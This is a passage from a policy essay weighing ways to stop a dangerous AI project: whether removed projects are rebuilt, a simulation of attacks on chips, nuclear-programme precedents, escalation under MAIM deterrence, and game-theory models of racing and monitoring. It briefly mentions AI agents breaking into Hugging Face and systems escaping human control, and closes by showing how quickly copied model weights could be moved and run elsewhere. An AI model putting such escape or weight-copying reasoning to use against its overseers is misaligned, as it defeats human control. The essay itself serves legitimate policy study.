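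Resilience is more promising against systems that their developers can still switch off, as OpenAI could with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Closing the easiest routes out of human control would raise the level of ability an AI system needs to escape for good. Nobody knows by how much, or how soon developers would build a system that reached the new level.

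## Whether a removed project comes back

After a dangerous AI project is removed, its developer can rebuild it or a rival can reach the same point. Removing the project delays the danger only until the first of these happens. Advocates of a worldwide halt mostly base their case on rivals. Supporters of MAIM also need to address rebuilding, because they would act against a state's leading project, and that state may have the money and determination to start again.

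A project needs skilled people and chips. The evidence on removing people comes from actual cases in a company, in armed groups and in a nuclear programme. Nobody has yet destroyed the chips of a frontier AI project, so the evidence on compute comes from a simulation and from attacks on nuclear sites.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led staff complaints about how Altman handled AI safety and commercial pressure. The complaints included allegations of lying and abusive behaviour. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its directors could replace the chief executive without asking the investors.

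Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, resigned the day he was dismissed. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new AI group to run and said their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

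OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the company but could not make the employees stay. Much of the project depended on what they knew, and Microsoft had the money, the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, a large part of the project would probably have restarted at Microsoft within weeks. A court order could not easily have prevented this, because California does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

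This is one case, and the board wanted the work to continue under an interim chief executive it appointed; it was not trying to stop a dangerous model. It told the staff very little about its reasons, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Employees who had seen good evidence of danger might have sided with the board. Still, anyone hoping to stop a project by removing its head should expect the staff to influence whether the removal lasts.

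Senior people who leave one AI project also tend to start another. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI shortly before starting the company in 2021. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024, and each then founded an AI company. A removal that drives out a few leading researchers can therefore increase the number of frontier developers.

### Armed groups and nuclear scientists

Political scientists have studied leadership removal mostly in armed groups, where governments kill or capture the people in charge. Three of the best-known studies reached conflicting conclusions.

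*When Heads Roll* (Jenna Jordan, 2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost a leader, and found that the loss generally did not make the group more likely to collapse. Large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Bryan Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost a leader ended sooner, though the effect faded as groups aged. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Patrick Johnston, 2012) compared 118 successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns. When an attempt succeeded, the government was more likely to win and the campaign was more likely to end quickly.

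Johnston's method is the most convincing of the three. Governments choose which groups to attack, and those groups may differ from the rest in ways that affect how long they survive. But whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck, so it is fairer to compare groups that lost a leader with groups that nearly did. His result suggests that removing a leader can matter a good deal in a war.

Losing a leader probably matters much less in an AI company. Price explains his finding by the nature of terrorist groups, which are violent, secretive and held together by belief, so a new leader has trouble taking over. A company has deputies, written records and an ordinary procedure for appointing a successor. It is also usually past the early stage at which Price found groups most vulnerable. All three studies examine what happened to the group, whereas a government worried about AI needs to know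 what happened to the technology. A company could collapse without delaying the technology if its researchers went to a competitor.

The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists is a closer comparison, since the attackers wanted to slow technical work. Assassins killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. Over roughly the same period, the number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rose from under 10,000 to about 19,000. The killings may have slowed other parts of the programme, such as weapon design, which a count of centrifuges would not show. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran's parliament responded within days by passing a law that ordered uranium enriched to a higher level, and this enrichment began in January 2021.

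Israel says its strikes in June 2025 killed at least 14 more scientists. Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed nuclear scientists. Soon after the June strikes, they said that losing individual scientists might delay a programme but was unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the bomb more. Removing Iran's political leadership has not settled whether its programme will come back either. The first strikes of the war that began on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and nine months later Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

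A nuclear weapons programme depends on relatively few people with secret knowledge, and Iran's programme survived the loss of some of its most important people. A frontier AI project should be easier to restart. OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees, rival companies employ people who can do the same work, and researchers have published many of the basic methods. The exception would be a project that relied on a new method only a handful of people understood. Even then, other researchers would know the method was possible, which is often a large part of the discovery.

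Violence by individuals against AI developers is a crime, and prominent advocates of a halt have condemned it. Yudkowsky, who wants governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks a worldwide ban, has repeatedly rejected attacks by individuals. He argues that they would leave every other developer working and make a treaty harder to get. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, requires its volunteers to be non-violent. Stop AI, an American group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, expelled a co-founder in 2025 after one of its leaders said the man had punched him. The co-founder disappeared days later, and the group warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company, but no attack took place.

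### A simulation of attacks on compute

If a removed project's researchers will find other employers, an attacker might hope to achieve more by destroying the chips they need. MIRI doubted in 2025 that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state, but it had no estimate of the delay. A simulation published in 2026 estimates the delay for the United States and China.

The simulation measures "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as the supply of chips. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The simulation's author sets the effective compute needed for a target, such as superintelligence, and estimates when each country would have enough to reach it. The estimate combines Romeo Dean's forecast of chip supply, the research group Epoch AI's data on existing clusters, and the AI Futures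 Project's model of how quickly software improves. Software improves more slowly when chips are scarce, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The delay from an attack is the extra time a country then needs to reach the target.

The scenarios differ in how much of the country's compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks the chip supply chain, whether it attacks once or repeatedly, and whether the government then gathers the surviving chips into one project. There are three levels of attack.

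In a minimal intervention, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing compute causes little delay, because companies are adding chips so quickly that new ones soon outnumber those lost. The maximum delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times as long. But such an attack works best years before the dangerous system is due, when most of the necessary chips have yet to be made, because later the developer will already have them.

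In the medium case, the attacker hits both data centres and the supply chain. The longest possible delay is not much longer than from attacking the supply chain alone, but the attack stays effective until a later date, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.

A **maximal** attack destroys 90% of a country's compute, then 90% of the new compute that comes into service each month. This causes by far the longest delays, and it amounts to a continuing war against another state's industry.

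The author advises treating an attack on compute as a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Yet a government would be most likely to consider an attack then, because it would finally have clear evidence of the danger. An attack several years earlier would achieve more with less destruction, but few leaders would risk a war on the basis of a forecast.

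Even a delay of several years would, by one estimate, require destroying several dozen sites, which is hard to describe as a narrow intervention against one project. Such an attack would be much harder for China than for the United States, because China would have far more American compute to destroy and would damage the supply of foreign chips that its own developers rely on.

The defender can also recover some of the loss by reorganising. In the simulation, the government gives the leading company 90% of all surviving compute and 90% of whatever the country builds later, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After some minimal attacks, the leading project ends up with more compute than it would have had without one.

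Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading AI company has 25. The company uses 37% of its compute to serve customers, the simulation's starting assumption, which leaves about 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 90% of everyone's compute, leaving the country with 10 units. If nobody reallocates the surviving compute, the company has fewer than 2 units for research. If the government gives the company 9 of the 10 units and tells it to stop serving customers, it can use all 9 for research. The research project would then have lost a little over 40% of its compute, while the country would have lost 90%. Businesses and other researchers would have to share the one remaining unit.

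### Why new chips matter more than old ones

A simpler example, also with invented numbers, shows why the simulation's results depend so heavily on what the country builds next. A country starts with 100 units and adds 150 over a year, or 12.5 a month. An attacker destroys 90 units.

- If the country keeps adding chips at the same rate, it makes good the loss in 90 ÷ 12.5 = 7.2 months.
- If the attack also cuts additions by 90%, the country adds only 15 units a year and needs 90 ÷ 15 = 6 years.

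The attacker destroys the same 90 units in both cases, but recovery takes ten times as long in the second because the attacker has also affected nearly everything the country would have built afterwards.

The country has not fully caught up after 7.2 months, because it would have had 190 units by then without the attack. But the lag matters less and less if construction keeps accelerating. Suppose the stock would have multiplied by 2.5 every year, and the attack removes 90 units without affecting later additions. Without the attack, the country would have reached 1,000 units after about two and a half years. The attack delays this by only about five weeks.

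Better algorithms shorten the recovery further. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the surviving 10 units could do the work of the original 100 in a little over two years, even without new chips. With 15 new units a year as well, recovery would take about 14 months, instead of six years without better algorithms. These times are too short because they assume that researchers with a tenth of their chips would keep finding better methods at the old pace. The simulation slows their progress, which is one reason its most severe attacks cause longer delays. Even so, research continues on the remaining chips, and an attacker cannot destroy what the researchers have already learned.

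### Whether the country would keep building

The simulation's most important assumption is that the attacked country keeps racing, with its government paying whatever is needed to keep construction on the original schedule. The author recognises that private investors and insurers might refuse to fund buildings that a foreign state has shown it will destroy, in which case the government would have to replace their money. Some governments would do so, but others might decide that the project was not worth it, as MAIM's supporters hope. The simulation therefore estimates how long an attack would delay a determined state, but provides little evidence about how many states would be that determined.

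Physical shortages could also slow rebuilding, whatever the government wants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre profitability and found that the time needed to get power matters most, more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Grid connections and permits already delay many projects. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), a small shortage of copper or of the steel used in transformers can delay a data centre by years.

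These shortages make a recovery in seven months look optimistic for a country that has to replace whole buildings. They would matter less if the buildings and their power supply survived and only the chips needed replacing, or if other sites were already close to completion. Carnegie and FPRI describe delays in a peacetime market, where an AI company has to wait its turn. A government in an emergency could waive permits and take electricity and transformers from less urgent users.

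Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran struck three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in retaliation for the attack of February 2026. The strikes confirm that commercial data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about rebuilding a frontier AI project, because they were part of a wider campaign against bases and infrastructure rather than an attempt to stop a training run.

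Another assumption that favours the attacker is that companies will keep concentrating their chips in very large clusters. After a first attack they would have good reason to spread them out, and the techniques for training one model across many sites are improving. The simulation also covers only attacks on compute. A state might achieve more by combining these with sanctions or milder forms of sabotage, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for those measures, which the author considers an important gap.

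So MAIM's threat could probably gain time but not a permanent stalemate. That may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope only that deterrence will hold for some years while states arrange something better. But the author expects the attacked state to move its project into protected sites under military control, trust its rival less and give priority to military uses of AI, so safety research might benefit little from the extra time. The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would gain about a year by agreement, without destroying anything. A year of cooperation could easily be worth more than three years of preparing for the next attack, though the two estimates rest on different assumptions.

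### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest real precedent for whether a state rebuilds, because, like AI projects, they need large sites, rare equipment and skilled people. The table compares three attacks on them.

| Attack | Delay claimed | What happened later | Did the work go underground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Israel said it had prevented an Iraqi bomb | Iraq had no bomb by 1991 but was close | Yes, into a secret programme |
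| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–2010 | American officials estimated 18 months to two years | Iran replaced the machines and kept expanding | Iran was already building a site inside a mountain |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian sites, June 2025 | From a few months to "obliterated" | Inspectors had seen no rebuilding by October 2026 | Unknown |

The most worrying precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme at the time. After the attack, Saddam Hussein secretly started one that relied on enriching uranium instead of running a reactor. In a 2005 article, Dan Reiter cited estimates that the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.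 Iraq replaced a site that foreign technicians and inspectors could visit with sites they did not know about.

Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know how fast the original programme would have gone. But Iraq's defeat in 1991 ended the secret programme, because inspectors could then find the equipment and supervise its destruction. If the raid did gain time, that time was useful because the defeat and inspections followed.

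Stuxnet was far more precise and killed nobody. American officials told the journalist David Sanger in 2012 that the wider campaign of cyberattacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, although some experts inside and outside government doubted it. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found little sign in the inspectors' records of a lasting slowdown and thought the attack might even have led Iran to run its machines better. Iran had begun its site inside the mountain at Fordow before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the worm did not drive the programme there.

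In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran agreed to remove about 13,000 centrifuges under inspection, far more than the roughly 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed. The agreement was also reversible, and Iran expanded enrichment again after the United States withdrew in 2018. But it had still achieved more than the sabotage, and while it lasted the other governments could see what Iran was doing.

The June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is the best evidence that force can keep a project from coming back. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon estimated it at up to two years. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic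 Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged site since the strikes. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had written earlier that year that Iran had made no effort to restore its ability to enrich, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*.

Iran has gone sixteen months without visible rebuilding, longer than the lowest estimates of how soon it could resume. But it may have chosen to wait, and it was under renewed attack for part of that time. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* notes that President Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason for going to war again in February 2026, although he had said that the first strikes "obliterated" the programme. These repeated attacks look more like the simulation's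 maximal attack than a single decisive strike.

Nobody outside Iran knows what remains of its nuclear program. On the day the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and it has not been able to check this stock since. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025 but have had no access to the bombed sites since. Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

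Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody has inspected. On 12 June 2025, it told the IAEA about a new facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels there, according to a Reuters report cited in Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, but nobody has confirmed its location or condition. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that the agency's inability to check the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. But a government deciding whether to strike again has much less information than it had before the first strike.

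A bombed AI project would probably return sooner than Iran's enrichment plants, because most of the differences between AI and uranium enrichment make the work easier to resume. Iran has to make or smuggle its centrifuges, while a large industry sells AI chips to anyone allowed to buy them and delivers more each year. An AI developer also has commercial rivals that would finish the work if it stopped, and Iran has none. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium may have survived the bombing, and copies of a model's weights are much easier to move and hide. The AI project's government would have the same reasons as Iran's to keep inspectors away.

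## Whether a limited attack stays limited

If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker may have to strike again, and every strike gives the other side another reason to retaliate. MAIM's supporters think a known escalation ladder would keep these exchanges small. Several critics disputed this in 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them that September.

The general reply from MAIM's defenders is that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. A government that feared a rival's project would be tempted to attack it even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

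Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. This is a large concession, because MAIM's main practical attraction is that a state can start alone. They think clear signals from one side would help, but by their own account rivals must cooperate to keep the conflict small.

### Seeing how close a rival is

A state that wants to stop only a dangerous project has to know which project is dangerous, and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in the magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could know this about each other:

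- Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor measures of progress. Better algorithms and model designs can matter as much, and a satellite can't see them. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model for much less than American companies were spending, and senior American officials said its release in January 2025 surprised them.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it and leaders can decide what it means.
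- At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe and China. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones.
- Spying can raise tensions, because an agent who finds out how far a rival has got can also steal its methods. Governments may also spread false information to make their own progress look slower.

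A state might mistakenly attack a harmless project, for example if China bought large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing until a rival had superintelligence.

False alarms could be common even if the analysts were good. Suppose a state watches 100 projects, 5 of which are dangerous. Its analysts recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise about 14 alarms, and nine or ten of those would concern harmless projects. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever dangerous projects are rare.

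Each government also has to consider what the other believes. If American officials think China is about to attack because it overestimates American progress, they have a reason to attack first. Chinese officials can work this out, which gives them a reason to attack even earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose reducing the danger with inspections and checks on where chips are. They are probably right about the source of the danger, but until the inspections exist, a state that follows their advice will be preparing attacks using the poor information Arnold describes. Inspectors who count chips could also miss a better algorithm.

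### Red lines that a rival can approach slowly

MIRI assesses MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the red line. The side making the threat must be able to state the line clearly and see when the rival crosses it. It must also be able and willing to carry out the threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. The rival's leaders must weigh harms and benefits when they decide.

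MIRI thinks MAIM's proposed red line, AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves, does not meet the conditions for such a line. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". A developer may also move toward automated research without intending to, since a model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers often make a model more capable after the main training, with further training or better tools, and a foreign government would struggle to track this.

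Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can be useful without being precise. The law relies on words such as "reasonable", and people still mostly know how to behave. Rivals could clarify the line by talking as the technology changes. If talking failed, a rival would learn from a mild attack that it had gone too far.

In legal disputes, courts decide what "reasonable" means and the parties usually accept the ruling. No court could do this for the United States and China, which weakens the legal comparison. A victim may also not notice covert sabotage, so a state that wants to send a message has to attack more openly, which makes retaliation more likely.

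MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. These are easier to see and would leave more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to this, but an earlier line covers many more developers, including harmless ones, which would make it much harder to call MAIM narrow.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

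Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and argues that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest.

| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Each side can see missiles coming | A rival may hide a project, or its abilities may be hard to judge |
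| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker hide its identity |
| The victim's weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a victim could still respond |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

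Hendrycks and Khoja say that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, since MAIM relies on disrupting projects in advance rather than retaliating against a known attacker. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its own assumptions have often been strained. Their reply is a good answer to the rows about attribution and surviving weapons, but it does not help with those about visibility, red lines or whether sabotage works.

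Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a different objection to the nuclear comparison. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a government loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back from attacking keeps its cities.

Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 to a government and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. Carrying on is then worth 10 on average, minus what the government spends, and giving up is worth nothing, so the government will carry on if it expects to spend less than 10. To change its mind, the attacker has to make sabotage succeed more than nine times out of ten or threaten something besides the project.

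MIRI similarly argues that if superintelligence might bring permanent security or world domination, a delay is a small loss compared with the possible gain. The attacker would therefore probably have to threaten wider punishment, and strategists generally consider such threats more likely to escalate than threats only to make a project fail. MIRI adds that deterrence might still work because leaders often dislike gambling, and some would refuse to risk a huge investment even when the odds favoured it.

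Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on their weaker claim, that the threat would at least slow a determined rival and expose its intentions. Other states could then consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify. If those steps included wider attacks, they would be conceding the critics' main point, that limited sabotage may work only if states are prepared to go further.

### Retaliation by the victim

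Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of a MAIM threat is that the target can make its own threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to take this seriously, and a missile strike would be even riskier. They might prefer possible American domination in the future to a nuclear war now.

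This is much the same American policy that Hendrycks and Khoja cite to show that a vague red line can deter. But if the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on a data centre, and so protect the AI project that MAIM is supposed to stop. Their statement that MAIM "doesn’t depend on retaliation" concerns the state making the threat, and doesn't address what that state should do if the victim retaliates.

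A government could use this weakness deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects the projects better and hides their progress. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement about red lines. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM calls the threat of all-out retaliation a plausible but destabilising option, and thinks states might come to treat the strategy as an act of war.

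Whether a limited attack escalates depends partly on which government cares more. A state that believed it was about to lose its independence might accept a large risk of war to stop a rival, but the rival might care just as much about finishing its AI project. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either government would be sure enough of the danger to act. Because training AI is a normal commercial activity today, the attacker would have to persuade its own public and its allies that bombing a data centre was justified.

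### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a terrible failure restrained leaders in the nuclear standoff but would not restrain them in a race to AGI. He analyses the decision to deploy AGI, not to sabotage a rival, but his argument bears on whether fear alone would keep either side cautious.

In the nuclear case, a state is considering a first strike that would destroy the enemy's weapons. It gains *V* if the strike succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. If the strike fails, retaliation causes damage *D*. Acting costs *I* either way. Waiting is worth zero because both countries survive. The strike is therefore worthwhile only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is above zero, which means the prize must be larger than

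*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The case for waiting gets stronger as retaliation becomes more damaging or more certain. With *I* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 100, the prize has to exceed 102. If the damage from retaliation doubles to 200, the prize has to exceed 202. A more reliable retaliatory force lowers *p*, and if *p* falls to 0.1 while *D* stays at 100, the prize has to exceed 910.

For AGI, *p* becomes the probability that the system does what its developer intends. If it doesn't, both countries lose *D*, whichever one deployed it. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy, and the one that waited will get nothing even if the system works. The country that goes first expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the one that waits expects −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever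 *V* is above *I*/*p*, which is 2 in this example, whether *D* is 100 or 200.

With a prize of 50 and *D* = 100, going first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and waiting is worth −50. Both countries would prefer that nobody deployed, yet each does better by going first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 2 to 102, and it would run from 2 to 202 if the catastrophe were twice as bad.

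Nothing in Tan's model restrains the two countries, because it compares going first only with going second. If both countries waited, each would get zero, which is much better than −26. Tan leaves this option out because he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to keep going. He cites an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is larger than the advantage of being first. So Tan's result depends on whether a government that waits can expect its rival to wait too. Inspections and agreements are meant to create that expectation.

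The assumption that the second country gets nothing is also doubtful. Wildeford and Delaney note that the second country might steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep its independence. In Tan's model, if the second country received 40% of the prize, the threshold for going first would rise from 2 to 10. If the two shared the prize equally, neither would have any reason to hurry. A penalty that fell only on the country that deployed would also again give countries a reason to hold back, because it would not cancel out.

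Tan's model does not include sabotage. A simple way to add it is to assume that whichever country is second stops the other's deployment half the time, without incurring losses or starting a war. Then *V* has to exceed 4 instead of 2. If sabotage worked nine times out of ten, *V* would have to exceed 20. The threat of sabotage makes going first less attractive, but the size of the catastrophe still does not affect the threshold. MAIM's ability to deter would therefore depend on how well sabotage works, and fear of a catastrophe would not make up for sabotage that usually fails.

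Tan also expects better monitoring to have mixed effects. A government can take the time to test its own system properly if it sees that its rival is years from AGI, but it may rush to deploy an unsafe system first if it sees that the rival is nearly finished. He would combine monitoring with a promise to share the benefits, so that coming second is less frightening.

### The shrinking time to respond

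Even an agreement that both sides want to keep may become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that pause AI development and watch each other for cheating. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it could learn less and less from the leader as the gap closed.

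Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap between their AIs looks the same. But the longer the pause lasts, the more chips a country has if it secretly restarts, and the sooner it catches up. The table shows how this affects the time the leading country has to respond and the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

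| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Is the agreement worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

"Discoveries per month" is the rate, *m*, at which inspectors would find a secret project if one existed. Their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). At the start of the pause, *m* is 0.032, which gives them a 32% chance within the 12 months that matter.

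A 32% chance of being caught is enough because of the payoffs Gan chose. Each country gets 2.5, before monitoring costs, from keeping the agreement and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, an open race follows and each country gets 1.0. At a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is therefore worth about 2.5, the same as cooperating. But a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, which might alarm a government that cared more about its security than about average payoffs.

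When the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race. In the example, the most they will pay for is a rate of 0.056 discoveries per month. That rate is enough only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, and the catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, has a five-year pause.

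How long the agreement would last depends a good deal on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until at least month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the planned 36-month pause is nearly over. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If responding to a discovery took two months, the agreement would last until month 10.9. If it also required both countries to do the same safety research, it would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in only 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

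Gan says these inputs are illustrative, not estimates. He also treats passing the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in his own example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The general point seems sound as long as compute keeps growing. If an agreement limited the supply of new chips, the response time would shrink more slowly, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

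In Gan's model, the victim of cheating responds by restarting its own AI development. Under MAIM, it would instead attack the cheater's project, which might take less time than catching up through research. But escalating from mild to severe measures also takes time. If a state needs two months to find out whether each measure has worked, it can try six measures in 12 months but only two in 5.7 months. As the time available to respond shrinks, the state has a stronger reason to act on weaker evidence, or to skip the mild measures and begin with a severe one.

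### Which attacks might stay limited

Supporters and critics disagree least about covert action, much of which is already routine between rivals. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which people playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. This is weak evidence, since there have been few such exercises and players risk nothing by staying calm. Arnold is less confident that even spying would stay contained, noting that botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War.

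The sharpest disagreement is over open cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors see them as the alternative to bombing, while Wildeford and Delaney think such an attack could provoke a nuclear threat. The victim's response would depend on the damage and on what it expected to happen next. A government that lost one data centre might wait for an explanation, but it would be less likely to wait if it thought the attack was the start of an attempt to disable its armed forces.

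Nobody in this debate is confident that a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre would stay limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat strikes as a last resort, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states may end up relying on them. They argue that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only credible threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects at all.

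Past attacks on nuclear programs are only somewhat reassuring. Stuxnet did not start a war, but the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again eight months later. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter either attack, whereas China and the United States both have them. Between those two countries, covert sabotage is therefore the kind of attack most likely to stay limited, but it is also the kind that a determined developer can most easily survive.

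## Why a copied or distributed system cannot be captured in one place

Sabotage, bombing and police raids all need a physical location to target. If police seize a data centre, they get its chips, the technicians on duty, the site's records and whatever copy of the weights is on its machines. They miss backups stored elsewhere and most of the researchers, who will be in an office in another city. A raid removes a finished model only if every copy was at the site, and police can't tell from the machines alone whether another copy exists.

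### Fourteen minutes to copy, decades to retrain

Suppose the finished model has 1.05 trillion weights, about as many as some of the larger open-weight models. At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can transfer the whole model in 14 minutes.

Whoever receives the file can run it on one server. A common design has eight accelerators, specialised chips for AI calculations, with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined 1,536 gigabytes can hold the weights and leave nearly 500 gigabytes for the work in progress.

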